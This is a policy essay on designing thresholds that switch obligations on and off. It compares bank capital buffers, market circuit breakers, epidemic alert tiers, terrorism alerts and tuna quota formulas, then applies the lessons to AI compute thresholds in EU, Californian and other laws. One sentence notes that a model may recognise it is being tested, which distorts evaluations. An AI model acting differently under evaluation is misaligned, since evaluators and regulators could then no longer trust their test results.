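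Evidence from 2020 suggests that releasing capital buffers supported lending. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero that March, and its regulator, judging its own decision, thought the effect on lending good enough to justify adopting a standing buffer a year later. *Countercyclical capital buffers and credit supply* (Dursun-de Neef, Schandlbauer and Wittig, 2023) also found that the releases supported lending by European banks. But governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were lending cheaply at the same time, so the buffer's separate contribution is hard to measure.

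*Caution: do not cross!* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) examines capital buffers that regulators had left in place but told banks they could use. It uses records of individual loans in the euro area and finds that banks with little capital above the requirement lent less than other banks, even after allowing for government support. These banks protected their capital ratios instead of using the buffers.

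These findings are consistent because an explicit release changes the requirement, while permission to fall below it leaves a bank unsure how investors and supervisors will react. Similarly, if an AI rule merely allows "flexibility" once the evidence improves, cautious companies may keep following it while bolder ones stop. It is better for a named body to declare that the obligation has ended.

### Trading halts and the magnet effect

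American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. A halt gives traders time to find information and money, and to decide whether a fall makes sense. The original thresholds were falls of 250 points (then about 12%) and 400 points in the Dow Jones index. By 27 October 1997, the first threshold had been raised to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading halted that day, and within half an hour of reopening, the market reached the next threshold and closed for the day. Regulators switched to percentages in 1998. The significance of a fixed compute threshold for AI can drift in a similar way.

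China started its own circuit breaker on the first trading day of 2016. On 4 January, the CSI 300 index fell by 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Soon after trading resumed, the index reached the 7% threshold, which closed the market. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The American version performed much better in March 2020.

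| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 5% fall, 15-minute halt | 7% fall, 15-minute halt |
| Second threshold | 7% fall, market closes | 13% fall, 15-minute halt |
| Third threshold | None | 20% fall, market closes |
| Times the first threshold fired | Twice in four trading days | Four times in eight trading days |
| Times the second threshold fired | Twice | Never |

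China's regulator partly blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush towards a nearby limit. Suppose the index is down 4.5% and a fund must sell shares that day. If trading halts at 5%, the fund may be unable to sell, so it sells now. Its sale and others like it push the index down to the 5% limit. After the first halt in China, traders had even more reason to sell quickly, because a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day. In the United States, the gap between the first halt and closure was 13 percentage points.

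Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that a circuit breaker can make traders sell earlier, which raises the chance that it is triggered. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar effect through a different mechanism. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't adjust their positions during a halt, so they sell some of their shares as one approaches, which lowers prices and increases volatility.

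The magnet effect is difficult to test on real markets, because prices that reach a limit were usually moving fast already. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied limits on individual shares in Taiwan and found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long halt. The American exchanges reviewed the halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had worked as intended and calmed the market, though the exchanges were assessing their own rule.

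China's experience is weaker evidence for the magnet effect than it looks. A ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire and the currency was falling, so many people had other reasons to sell. The index also fell by about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January, when no circuit breaker was in force. The magnet effect probably made the first week worse, but it did not create the pressure to sell.

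The effect seems strongest when the next threshold is close and crossing it shuts people out for a long time. An AI developer could have a similar incentive to release early, perhaps before finishing its tests, if a rule restricted new releases from a known date or capability level but exempted existing products. A mild first obligation, well below the severe one, would weaken that incentive, as would applying the obligation to models already on the market.

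### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s, American regulators often let failing savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of capital thresholds at which regulators must intervene. A bank with capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets can count as "well capitalized". Below 8%, it must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or put it under outside control.

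The rule appears to have changed banks' behavior. Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after it came in, without taking on more credit risk to compensate. In data from 2001 and 2003, Edge and Meisenzahl found that banks only slightly over the 10% threshold, many of them large, held most banking assets. That is a success if 10% is safe, but a small loss can push much of the system below the threshold at once.

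In the 2008 crisis, the thresholds were triggered too late. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of assets, the losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through it. Capital is a lagging signal because it falls only when a bank recognizes its losses, often long after it made the bad loans that caused them. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized just before it failed in March 2023, although the unrecognized losses on its bonds were almost as large as its capital.

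Making the response automatic therefore helped little when the measurement was late. A trigger based on recorded AI incidents would have the same flaw, because it counts harm that has already happened. Incident reports can help tighten a rule, but they can't replace tests before release. Developers might also do as the banks did and aim for results just inside a threshold, so evaluators should treat a cluster of models barely below it as a warning.

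### Differences between banks and AI developers

An AI rule should impose obligations quickly and lift them slowly, the reverse of the Basel capital buffer. Banks build capital slowly so that they can use it up when danger arrives. AI safeguards don't get used up, and people need them most when the danger is real. Safeguards do take time to build, as capital does, but the model that caused the concern could be out of use before a year's notice ended.

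AI regulators also can't set thresholds the way the Basel committee did. The committee compared candidate levels with 24 past banking crises and chose 2 and 10 percentage points because the credit gap had usually passed them in time. AI has not caused a catastrophe of the kind that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, so nobody can check how often a proposed level would have given warning. The credit gap was unreliable even with decades of quarterly data, so AI thresholds deserve less confidence, and their designers should expect to correct them.

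Corrections are easier to trust when they come from a body like the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which has a legal duty to set the countercyclical capital buffer rate every quarter, publishes its reasons and doesn't earn more when the requirement falls. American regulators can close a bank that stays below the minimum capital requirement. A company that writes its own AI framework can copy the published strategy, fixed dates and minimum periods, but it has a financial interest in loosening its own requirements, and no regulator has comparable power over it.

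## Evidence from epidemics, security alerts and fisheries

Health departments, security agencies and fishing nations have also tied restrictions to signals they could not measure well. Their rules include separate on- and off-thresholds, dwell times, expiry dates and formulas agreed in advance. Some of the evidence for these rules comes from their use in practice, but much of it comes from simulations, in which everyone behaves as the model assumes.

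### Simulated thresholds in Report 9

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic rule with two thresholds. Imperial College London released the paper as Report 9 on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown. Under the rule, population-wide social distancing and school and university closures would start when weekly new intensive-care cases rose above an on-threshold, and stop when they fell below an off-threshold. People with symptoms would isolate throughout, and their households would quarantine. The team chose intensive-care cases because testing was most complete for the sickest patients.

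In one example, measures that started at 100 cases a week and stopped at 50 were in force about two-thirds of the time. The table, which is for a slightly more infectious virus, shows the effect of raising the on-threshold while keeping the off-threshold at a quarter of it.

| Weekly intensive-care cases that start the measures | Deaths in two years | Peak intensive-care beds needed | Time in force |
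|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

With no measures at all, the model gave 510,000 deaths. Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds in an emergency.

Raising the on-threshold from 60 to 400 multiplied deaths by 4.5 but cut the time under restrictions by only seven percentage points. A little algebra explains why. If infections grow at a rate *g* while the measures are off and shrink at a rate *d* while they are on, the two balance in the long run only if the measures are on for *g*/(*g* + *d*) of the time. Neither threshold appears in that fraction, so acting late gains very little freedom. (The small gain in the table probably comes from the immunity that people acquire by being ill.)

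The same reasoning applies to the off-threshold. With an on-threshold of 400, raising the off-threshold from a quarter of that level to three quarters increased deaths from 39,000 to 51,000. It did not affect peak demand for beds or the share of time under restrictions. A lower off-threshold lengthened both the periods of restriction and the breaks between them, so a wide gap between the thresholds did not increase the total time under restrictions. In the earlier example with test scores, a wide gap did add time, because it kept restrictions on safe models. The results differ because a lockdown lowers the signal that triggered it. Safeguards on an AI model do not make the model less capable, so people designing an AI rule can't count on this advantage.

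The thresholds mattered much less when the measures were too weak. When schools and universities stayed open, deaths were between 85,000 and 98,000 at every on-threshold in the table, and peak demand was about twice the number of beds. Fine-tuning a trigger helps little if the obligation it activates can't control the danger.

Ferguson and colleagues also expected a delay of two to three weeks before new measures affected hospital numbers. If cases double every five days, they grow seven- to eighteenfold in that time. The on-threshold has to be low enough to allow for this growth, just as an AI trigger needs a buffer. For the most infectious version of the virus they considered, the measures had to start by the time there were 200 cases a week, or intensive care would be overwhelmed.

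All these figures come from a model built on the assumption that people would comply equally well each time the measures returned. Britain never adopted the rule, so the figures can't be checked against real outcomes.

### California's dwell times

For about nine months from September 2020, California used fixed thresholds to place each of its 58 counties in one of four tiers, based on new cases per 100,000 people and the share of tests that came back positive. The tier determined which businesses could open. Mt. SAC's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020), a college's summary of the plan, gives the original conditions for loosening restrictions. A county had to spend at least three weeks in its tier and meet the next tier's criteria in two consecutive weekly evaluations, and it could move only one tier at a time.

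The three-week dwell time came from experience. The state's health secretary, Mark Ghaly, said two weeks "wasn't enough" in the earlier reopening, because officials needed a full incubation period and a little longer to see the effect of each change (Hagerty, 2020). A good dwell time for any rule is at least as long as the last change takes to show up in the data.

Counties could also move back to a stricter tier. This happened after two consecutive weeks of worse figures, and businesses then had at most three days to comply, according to *Back to Work California's Blueprint for a Safer Economy*, a guide by the law firm BCLP.

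These conditions would have prevented a lot of flipping between tiers. Suppose a county's true case rate is exactly on a threshold, so each week's figure is equally likely to fall on either side. With a single threshold and no other conditions, the county would change tier every two weeks on average. Under California's rules, it would take an average of six weeks to move to the stricter tier and seven to move back, so it would change tier every six and a half weeks on average, or about three times in 20 reviews. The earlier example, with on- and off-thresholds one standard deviation either side of the true level, had the same rate of changes. The calculation assumes errors are independent from week to week, which is doubtful for an epidemic.

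Waiting for confirmation is riskier when the figures are getting worse. Each evaluation used data that were 8 to 14 days old, and the second evaluation came a week after the first. With three more days allowed for compliance, restrictions could take effect 24 days after the first bad week began. In November 2020, as the winter wave grew, the state gave itself the power to reassign counties on any day and more than once a week, but kept the three-week minimum for loosening. The state would have done better to write this difference into the rule at the start than to change the tightening procedure while cases were rising fast.

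The other changes mostly made loosening harder. Counties could impose tighter restrictions than the state's but not looser ones. The California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint For a Safer Economy* added a requirement for neighborhoods with poor living conditions, which had 24% of the population but 40% of the cases. A county could move to a looser tier only if the share of positive tests in those neighborhoods was also low enough. As vaccination advanced in the spring of 2021, the state raised the case rates allowed in each tier, which was reasonable because a given number of cases now led to fewer deaths.

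In *Beyond the Blueprint for a Safer Economy*, the California Department of Public Health announced that the state would end the tiers and fully reopen the economy on 15 June 2021 if enough vaccine was available and hospitalizations were low and stable. The state kept the option of changing the date, but reopened on that day. The tiers' effect on deaths is unknown because there is no comparable winter without them. But they show that a government can keep a burdensome trigger in place through a crisis, revise it several times and then end it on terms it announced beforehand.

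### How Austin chose its thresholds

Most places set their epidemic thresholds by expert judgement, but Austin, Texas, used optimization. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*. The city based its rule on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. The researchers preferred this signal to case counts, which depended on how much testing took place, and to deaths, which came weeks after infection.

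They simulated 300 possible epidemics under different sets of thresholds. A set was acceptable only if intensive care stayed within capacity in at least 95% of the simulations. They then looked for the acceptable set with the lowest social and economic cost, assuming that each stage cost ten times as much per day as the next milder one. Under the resulting set, restrictions tightened when admissions averaged 10, 20 and 120 a day. Restrictions loosened at the same levels, but the city had to stay in each stage for at least 14 days, which served the same purpose as a gap between the thresholds for tightening and loosening.

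The researchers then tested the thresholds, and some alternatives, on 300 new simulations.

| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimized, two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| France's thresholds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute's thresholds | 42 | 0% |

The intermediate stages reduced the time in lockdown from 65 days to 14, because a moderate restriction early on often made the severe one unnecessary. The French rule did badly on both measures because it was triggered only when COVID-19 patients filled 60% of intensive-care beds, which happens after admissions rise. However, the researchers compared the rules in the same model they had used to choose Austin's thresholds, which gave their own rule an advantage. The result also depends on the assumption that the strictest stage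 is ten times as bad as the one below it. If people thought it was only three times as bad, the best rule would probably use it sooner.

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of the intensive-care beds available for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they were short of staff and had more patients with other illnesses. The researchers repeated the optimization and found that the two strictest stages should start earlier. City leaders worried that changing the thresholds immediately would undermine public trust, so they announced the change only when admissions began to rise, before the new thresholds were reached. The strictest stage began on 23 December. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021.

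By March 2021, Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas overall. The counties around Houston, Dallas and San Antonio all had higher rates. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the counties differ in many other ways, and Austin's mayor and chief medical officer co-wrote the paper. Staying just within capacity once also can't confirm a 95% guarantee.

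Later modelling shows that waiting a few weeks to loosen restrictions can greatly reduce risk. UT Austin (2021) estimated that moving to a milder stage on 7 April 2021 would have carried a 48% chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity. The estimates for three later dates that month were 31%, 6% and 3%.

The rule was less successful in summer 2021, when the more contagious Delta variant arrived. By then, the strictest stage, Stage 5, started at 50 to 90 admissions a day, depending on how fast they were rising. CultureMap Austin's *Austin officially moves back to Stage 5 risk level for COVID-19* reported that the average had been above 50 for several days, and had reached 67, by the time officials declared Stage 5 in early August. But the Austin Monitor's *Austin area moves to Stage 5 risk as Covid-19 hospitalizations continue to soar* (2021) noted that the state's governor had barred local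 governments from requiring masks or vaccination. The City of Austin described its stages as recommendations for individuals. On 27 August, about 231 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care, more than the 200 beds that hospitals had counted on the previous winter.

Delta might have caused this even with binding rules. But the trigger detected the surge and the city had little power to act on it, a problem that better thresholds would not have solved.

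### The color-coded terrorism alert

The American terrorism alert system is the clearest real example of the ratchet that critics of late off-thresholds fear. The United States introduced it in March 2002 with five levels, from green (low) to red (severe), and started it at yellow, the middle level. Officials changed the level 16 times, according to Security Magazine, but never lowered it below yellow.

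Officials did sometimes lower the alert level from orange. Between September 2002 and the end of 2003, the government raised the whole country to orange five times, and each time returned it to yellow within 10 to 30 days. Several of these alerts concerned a period with an obvious end, such as the anniversary of the September 11 attacks or the winter holidays, and officials cited the end of that period when they lowered the level.

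The alert for airlines had no such end. In August 2006, after the discovery of a plot against flights from Britain, the government raised the level to orange for all commercial aviation in the United States. The DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page shows that it was still orange in November 2010, more than four years later. (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the system.)

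In 2009, the department asked a task force to review the alert. The task force found that the level "more easily moves up than comes down" and that the public was at best indifferent to it (findings reproduced in Security Debrief). Officials are probably slow to lower an alert because they will be blamed if an attack follows, while nobody is likely to lose a job for leaving it in place too long. The task force proposed that any raised alert should return to a lower baseline within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. It also wanted written criteria for issuing alerts and a public explanation afterward of what had happened to the threat.

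The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) replaced the color-coded threat levels in 2011. DHS's *NTAS Process* (2011) required every alert to have an end date. The alert ends on that date unless an official issues an extension.

At first the new system had the opposite problem. AMWA, an association of water agencies, noted in December 2015 that the department had never issued an alert, because the threshold was so high. The department therefore added bulletins for more general threats. These also had expiry dates, but officials kept renewing them, and OODA Loop reported that the department had extended a bulletin in place since 2015. An expiry date does little to limit a warning if renewing it takes no effort and requires no new evidence.

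The bulletins did eventually lapse. One expired on 24 November 2023, and *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) records that the next came on 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran. The country went 19 months without a bulletin, whereas the color-coded system never dropped to either of its two lowest levels in nine years. This is the best real-world evidence that expiry dates can stop a ratchet, although the threat also changed over those years.

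When alerts expire by default, an agency that is closed or distracted looks the same as one that sees no danger. The June 2025 bulletin ended that September, and the department issued no replacement when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), Charles Sowell, a former intelligence official, argued that the silence was hard to justify. The alert website had gone without updates since 17 February because of a lapse in government funding. Salon (2026) reported in mid-March that there was still no advisory. Without seeing the intelligence, outsiders can't tell whether the department should have issued one.

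An AI obligation with an expiry date could fail in the same way if the regulator lost its funding just before a renewal decision. One solution is to extend the obligation automatically for a short, fixed time before it lapses if the review has not taken place. Routine renewal is probably less of a danger for AI than it was for bulletins, because a company with an expensive obligation has good reason to challenge its renewal, whereas a bulletin places little burden on anyone.

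### The southern bluefin tuna procedure

Fisheries managers have gone further than those who handle epidemics or security alerts in agreeing on a rule before seeing the data. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a worldwide catch limit for a valuable fish whose numbers had fallen very low by the 2000s. The CCSBT traces its approach to a breakdown in decision-making under high uncertainty. In 2011, its members adopted a management procedure, a fixed formula for turning data into a quota, and in 2019 they replaced it with a new version.

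The current formula uses three measurements (CCSBT, 2025). Scientists estimate the number of two-year-old fish by taking DNA from some of them, releasing them, and checking how many turn up in later catches. They estimate the number of adults by looking for close relatives among the fish they sample, since relatives are easier to find in a small population. The third measurement is how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of effort. The measurements have different weaknesses, so a single error is less likely to affect all three.

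Several features keep the quota stable. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* set quotas for three years at a time and, after the first period, left a year between calculating a quota and applying it. The quota can't change by more than 3,000 tonnes from one period to the next, and it stays the same if the formula calls for a change of less than 100 tonnes. The quota for 2024–2026 was 20,647 tonnes, so it could rise or fall by at most about 15% for the following three years.

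A cap on each change limits the harm from one misleading measurement, but it also delays the response to a real collapse. ICCAT, the body that manages Atlantic bluefin tuna, addresses this by letting quotas rise by at most 20% between periods but fall by up to 35% (ICCAT, 2023). AI obligations that vary in amount could likewise tighten in larger steps than they loosen.

The tuna procedure also has an escape clause for exceptional circumstances. Each year, scientists check whether new data fall outside the range they considered when they tested the formula. If so, they advise the members, who decide what to do. In CCSBT's example from 2012, an aerial survey produced a very low figure at the edge of that range. The scientists recommended no change to the quota because the formula had coped with low numbers of young fish in the tests. They also called for more analysis the following year.

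In 2026, the surprise was in the other direction, and the scientists judged an unusually high catch-rate estimate for 2025 to be an exceptional circumstance. According to CCSBT, the members noted this advice and agreed on 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029, including the full increase that the formula had produced a year earlier. Declaring exceptional circumstances therefore starts a review without suspending the rule. The clause is much harder to abuse than a company's promise that lapses when a competitor gets close, because its condition concerns the evidence for the formula and not the burden of following it.

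The members replaced the 2011 formula because the aerial survey it relied on ended. They developed a new formula around new measurements and tested it as a whole, rather than simply substituting another number. AI evaluators will face this problem far more often because their tests go out of date quickly.

### Testing a rule by simulation

These tests are called management strategy evaluation. Scientists first build many computer models of the fish stock that fit past data but differ on unknowns, such as how many young fish survive. The tuna commission's models also include plausible amounts of illegal and unreported fishing, as CCSBT notes. The scientists then run the proposed rule in each model for decades of simulated time. Each year, the computer generates survey data with realistic errors, the rule turns the data into a quota, simulated boats catch the fish, and the remaining stock produces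 the next year's data.

Members decide beforehand what the rule should achieve. The 2011 tuna formula had to give a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original level by 2035. The 2019 version also had to give a 50% chance of reaching 30%. Scientists adjust the formula until it meets its target across the whole set of models. For Atlantic bluefin, the goals include high catches, stable quotas and no more than a 15% chance of the stock falling below a danger level. The method makes the trade-offs explicit without requiring members to agree on which model is right. Because everyone can see how often a formula fails, it is also much harder to argue for one that is merely convenient.

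The 2026 assessment estimated the stock's capacity to reproduce at 28% of the original level, up from 23% in 2023, and projected that the stock would reach the 2035 target by 2028. The ranges for the two estimates overlap (21–37% and 21–29%), so the recent increase is less certain than the recovery since the 2000s. No similar stock without a procedure is available for comparison, so favorable conditions at sea may account for some of the improvement.

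Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) reported that members were arguing about how to divide the catch between countries, but not about the total. A formula had settled the total, which had once caused the breakdown, though it probably helped that everyone could catch more fish under the formula.

### Simulating an AI trigger

The same method could test a rule for AI. The earlier example had a 13.8-point buffer on Epoch AI's capability index, with safeguards ready three to nine months after a model passes the on-threshold, depending on when the next review falls. Suppose the designers assign probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% to growth of 14, 28 and 42 points a year. These probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out measurement error.

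| Growth per year | Probability | Safeguards late with a 13.8-point buffer | Safeguards late with a 21-point buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 points | 40% | 51% | 0% |
| 42 points | 10% | 84% | 50% |
| Overall | | 29% | 5% |

A buffer that works perfectly at the expected growth rate fails 29% of the time once designers account for uncertainty about growth. Widening the buffer to 21 points reduces the failure rate to 5%. The drawback is that, if growth turns out to be 14 points a year, safeguards will be ready an average of 12 months before they are needed, instead of six. Whoever sets the rule's objectives should decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, as the members of a fisheries commission do.

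A serious version would run thousands of simulations with sudden jumps in capability, noisy tests and several competing rules. Much of the information it needs is missing, most importantly how test scores relate to actual harm. Tuna scientists can check their models against decades of catches, but AI has no comparable record. Evaluators also know little about errors that all their tests share, such as those that arise when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

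The designers would also have to model how developers behave. Developers might make only weak efforts to bring out a model's abilities, or stop training just short of a threshold, much as some fishers leave catches unreported. The designers would need to know how much each safeguard reduces harm, which is hard to learn from experience because a prevented attack often leaves no trace. The effect of a fishing quota is much easier to judge because later surveys show whether the stock has grown. Someone would also have to state an acceptable chance of acting too late.

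These gaps rule out a precise estimate of how safe a trigger is. A simulation could still eliminate rules that do badly under almost any assumptions, and compare a wider buffer with faster reviews or a longer dwell time. The range of conditions it tested would also define exceptional circumstances for an AI rule. If the designers had tested growth of up to 42 points a year and then measured 50, the rule would need an immediate review, and they would have agreed to that before any company had a model to defend.

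## AI laws and licensing proposals

AI laws use much simpler triggers than the tuna commission's formula. Most set a fixed threshold for the computation used to train a model and impose duties on developers whose models exceed it. The laws differ mainly in who can change the threshold and how a developer can get out of the duties.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The formal trigger is a capability threshold, "high impact capabilities", but in practice training compute usually determines which models meet it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, the law presumes these capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This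 is precautionary activation, since the duties start before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

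The Commission can also designate a model, including one below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

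This wait works as a dwell time. Suppose the Commission assessed a borderline model every month, and each assessment had a 50% chance of finding systemic risk. Without a waiting period, the model's status would change about six times a year. If the Commission reconsidered a designation only every six months, the status would change about 1.7 times a year, and the model would be designated 86% of the time. Requiring new reasons should reduce the number of changes further, because a better score obtained by chance on the same test is unlikely to count as a new reason. The Commission can designate a model on any day, but the provider must wait six months to challenge the decision, which is consistent with the theory's recommendation to treat the two directions differently.

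Article 52 limits when the provider may ask for a reassessment but doesn't expressly stop the Commission from lifting a designation sooner, so the six-month wait isn't a strict dwell time. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, which means a designation could last much longer than six months.

The wait applies only to models that the Commission has designated. For a model covered by the compute presumption, Article 52 lets the provider contest the classification at the time of notification, but provides for no later request. The model's training compute will never fall, so the duties end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments or raises the threshold above that total. Providers therefore have fewer ways to end the duties when a model is classified by compute, the cruder signal, than when the Commission has examined it individually. Heim and Koessler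 (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept precautions based on compute alone, but want regulators to be able to remove them later if they prove unnecessary, which the EU's rule allows only in part.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports this power because algorithmic progress soon makes any fixed threshold outdated.

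The Commission has so far been slow to use its power to revise the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models would probably pass it within months. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left the threshold at 10²⁵. Without a deadline for using it, the power to revise the threshold does little to keep the trigger up to date.

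### Repealed federal rules and the state laws that followed

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Companies training models above it had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results to the government. The threshold was interim, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

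A week before that, the outgoing administration had issued an export-control rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, and restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unusually, the rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model with openly published weights, so the threshold for restriction would have risen automatically as open models improved. But the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so the mechanism was never tested.

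Both rules came from the executive branch, so one president could create them without Congress and the next could remove them the same way. Neither step required a change in measured AI risk, so a gap between thresholds or a dwell time would not have saved either rule.

The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations has outlasted the executive order that introduced it. California's SB 53, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) dates to September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that South Korea's definition of high-performance AI partly relies on the same threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect three weeks after SB 53. The Korean threshold is set in a government decree, which is easier to amend than a statute.

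California added a second condition, based on revenue. The duty to publish a safety framework falls on large frontier developers, which the law defines by a revenue threshold of $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

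The revenue test is the only part of California's trigger that can easily switch off. A company that has once trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer, but if its revenue falls from $510 million to $490 million, the heavier duties no longer apply to it the following year, even though its models are just as capable. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply but is a weak guide to which are dangerous. The leading companies earn so much more than $500 million that the test will rarely change their status. It matters more for a small company with a very capable model, which may never come under the heavier duties.

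SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. The EU can update its definitions without new legislation but has no regular schedule for reviewing them. Each could close its gap by adopting the other's mechanism.

### Moving a compute threshold up or down

Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Evidence that models just above the threshold pose little risk would be a reason to raise it. Cheaper computation also brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold, which makes the rule more burdensome for them and oversight more expensive for the regulator. The regulator might also have reason to lower the threshold if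 attackers became more numerous or more capable, and could accept a higher one if society became better able to withstand attacks.

These reasons lead to different formulas. According to Heim and Koessler, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models would therefore have to quadruple every year, while one meant to cover a fixed level of ability would have to fall as algorithms improve. The table starts each version at 10²⁵ FLOP and assumes, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

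| Years after the law passes | Fixed number | Formula that follows the largest models | Formula that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, the two formulas differ by a factor of more than 1,700. A law that only told a regulator to "adjust the threshold for technical progress" would allow any value in that range, so the legislature has to state what the threshold is for.

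A formula that follows the largest models keeps the list of regulated companies short, but it gradually exempts models as capable as those that caused the original concern. That is acceptable if people have learned by then that such models are safe, or have built defences against them. A formula that follows the danger instead would cover a great many small developers within a few years. A fixed threshold is a compromise between the two and requires no calculation.

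Raising a compute threshold once doesn't help for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, and review it periodically. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it will also grow tenfold in about 20 months, so the periodic review matters more than the increase.

A fixed threshold lets a company planning a training run tell in advance whether the run will exceed it. Bertuzzi describes the EU as facing a dilemma between adaptability and legal predictability. A formula based on the largest recent models would make one company's duties depend on its competitors' training runs and on those competitors' self-reported figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to verify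 reported compute. A workable compromise would be to recalculate the threshold on the same day each year, by a published method, and apply it only to training runs that begin afterwards.

A threshold set in dollars adjusts partly automatically as the price of computation changes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). If the price of computation halves, $100 million buys twice as much, so the threshold doubles in FLOP without any action by the legislature. This keeps small companies exempt, but anyone worried about better algorithms would want the threshold in FLOP to fall, because such algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

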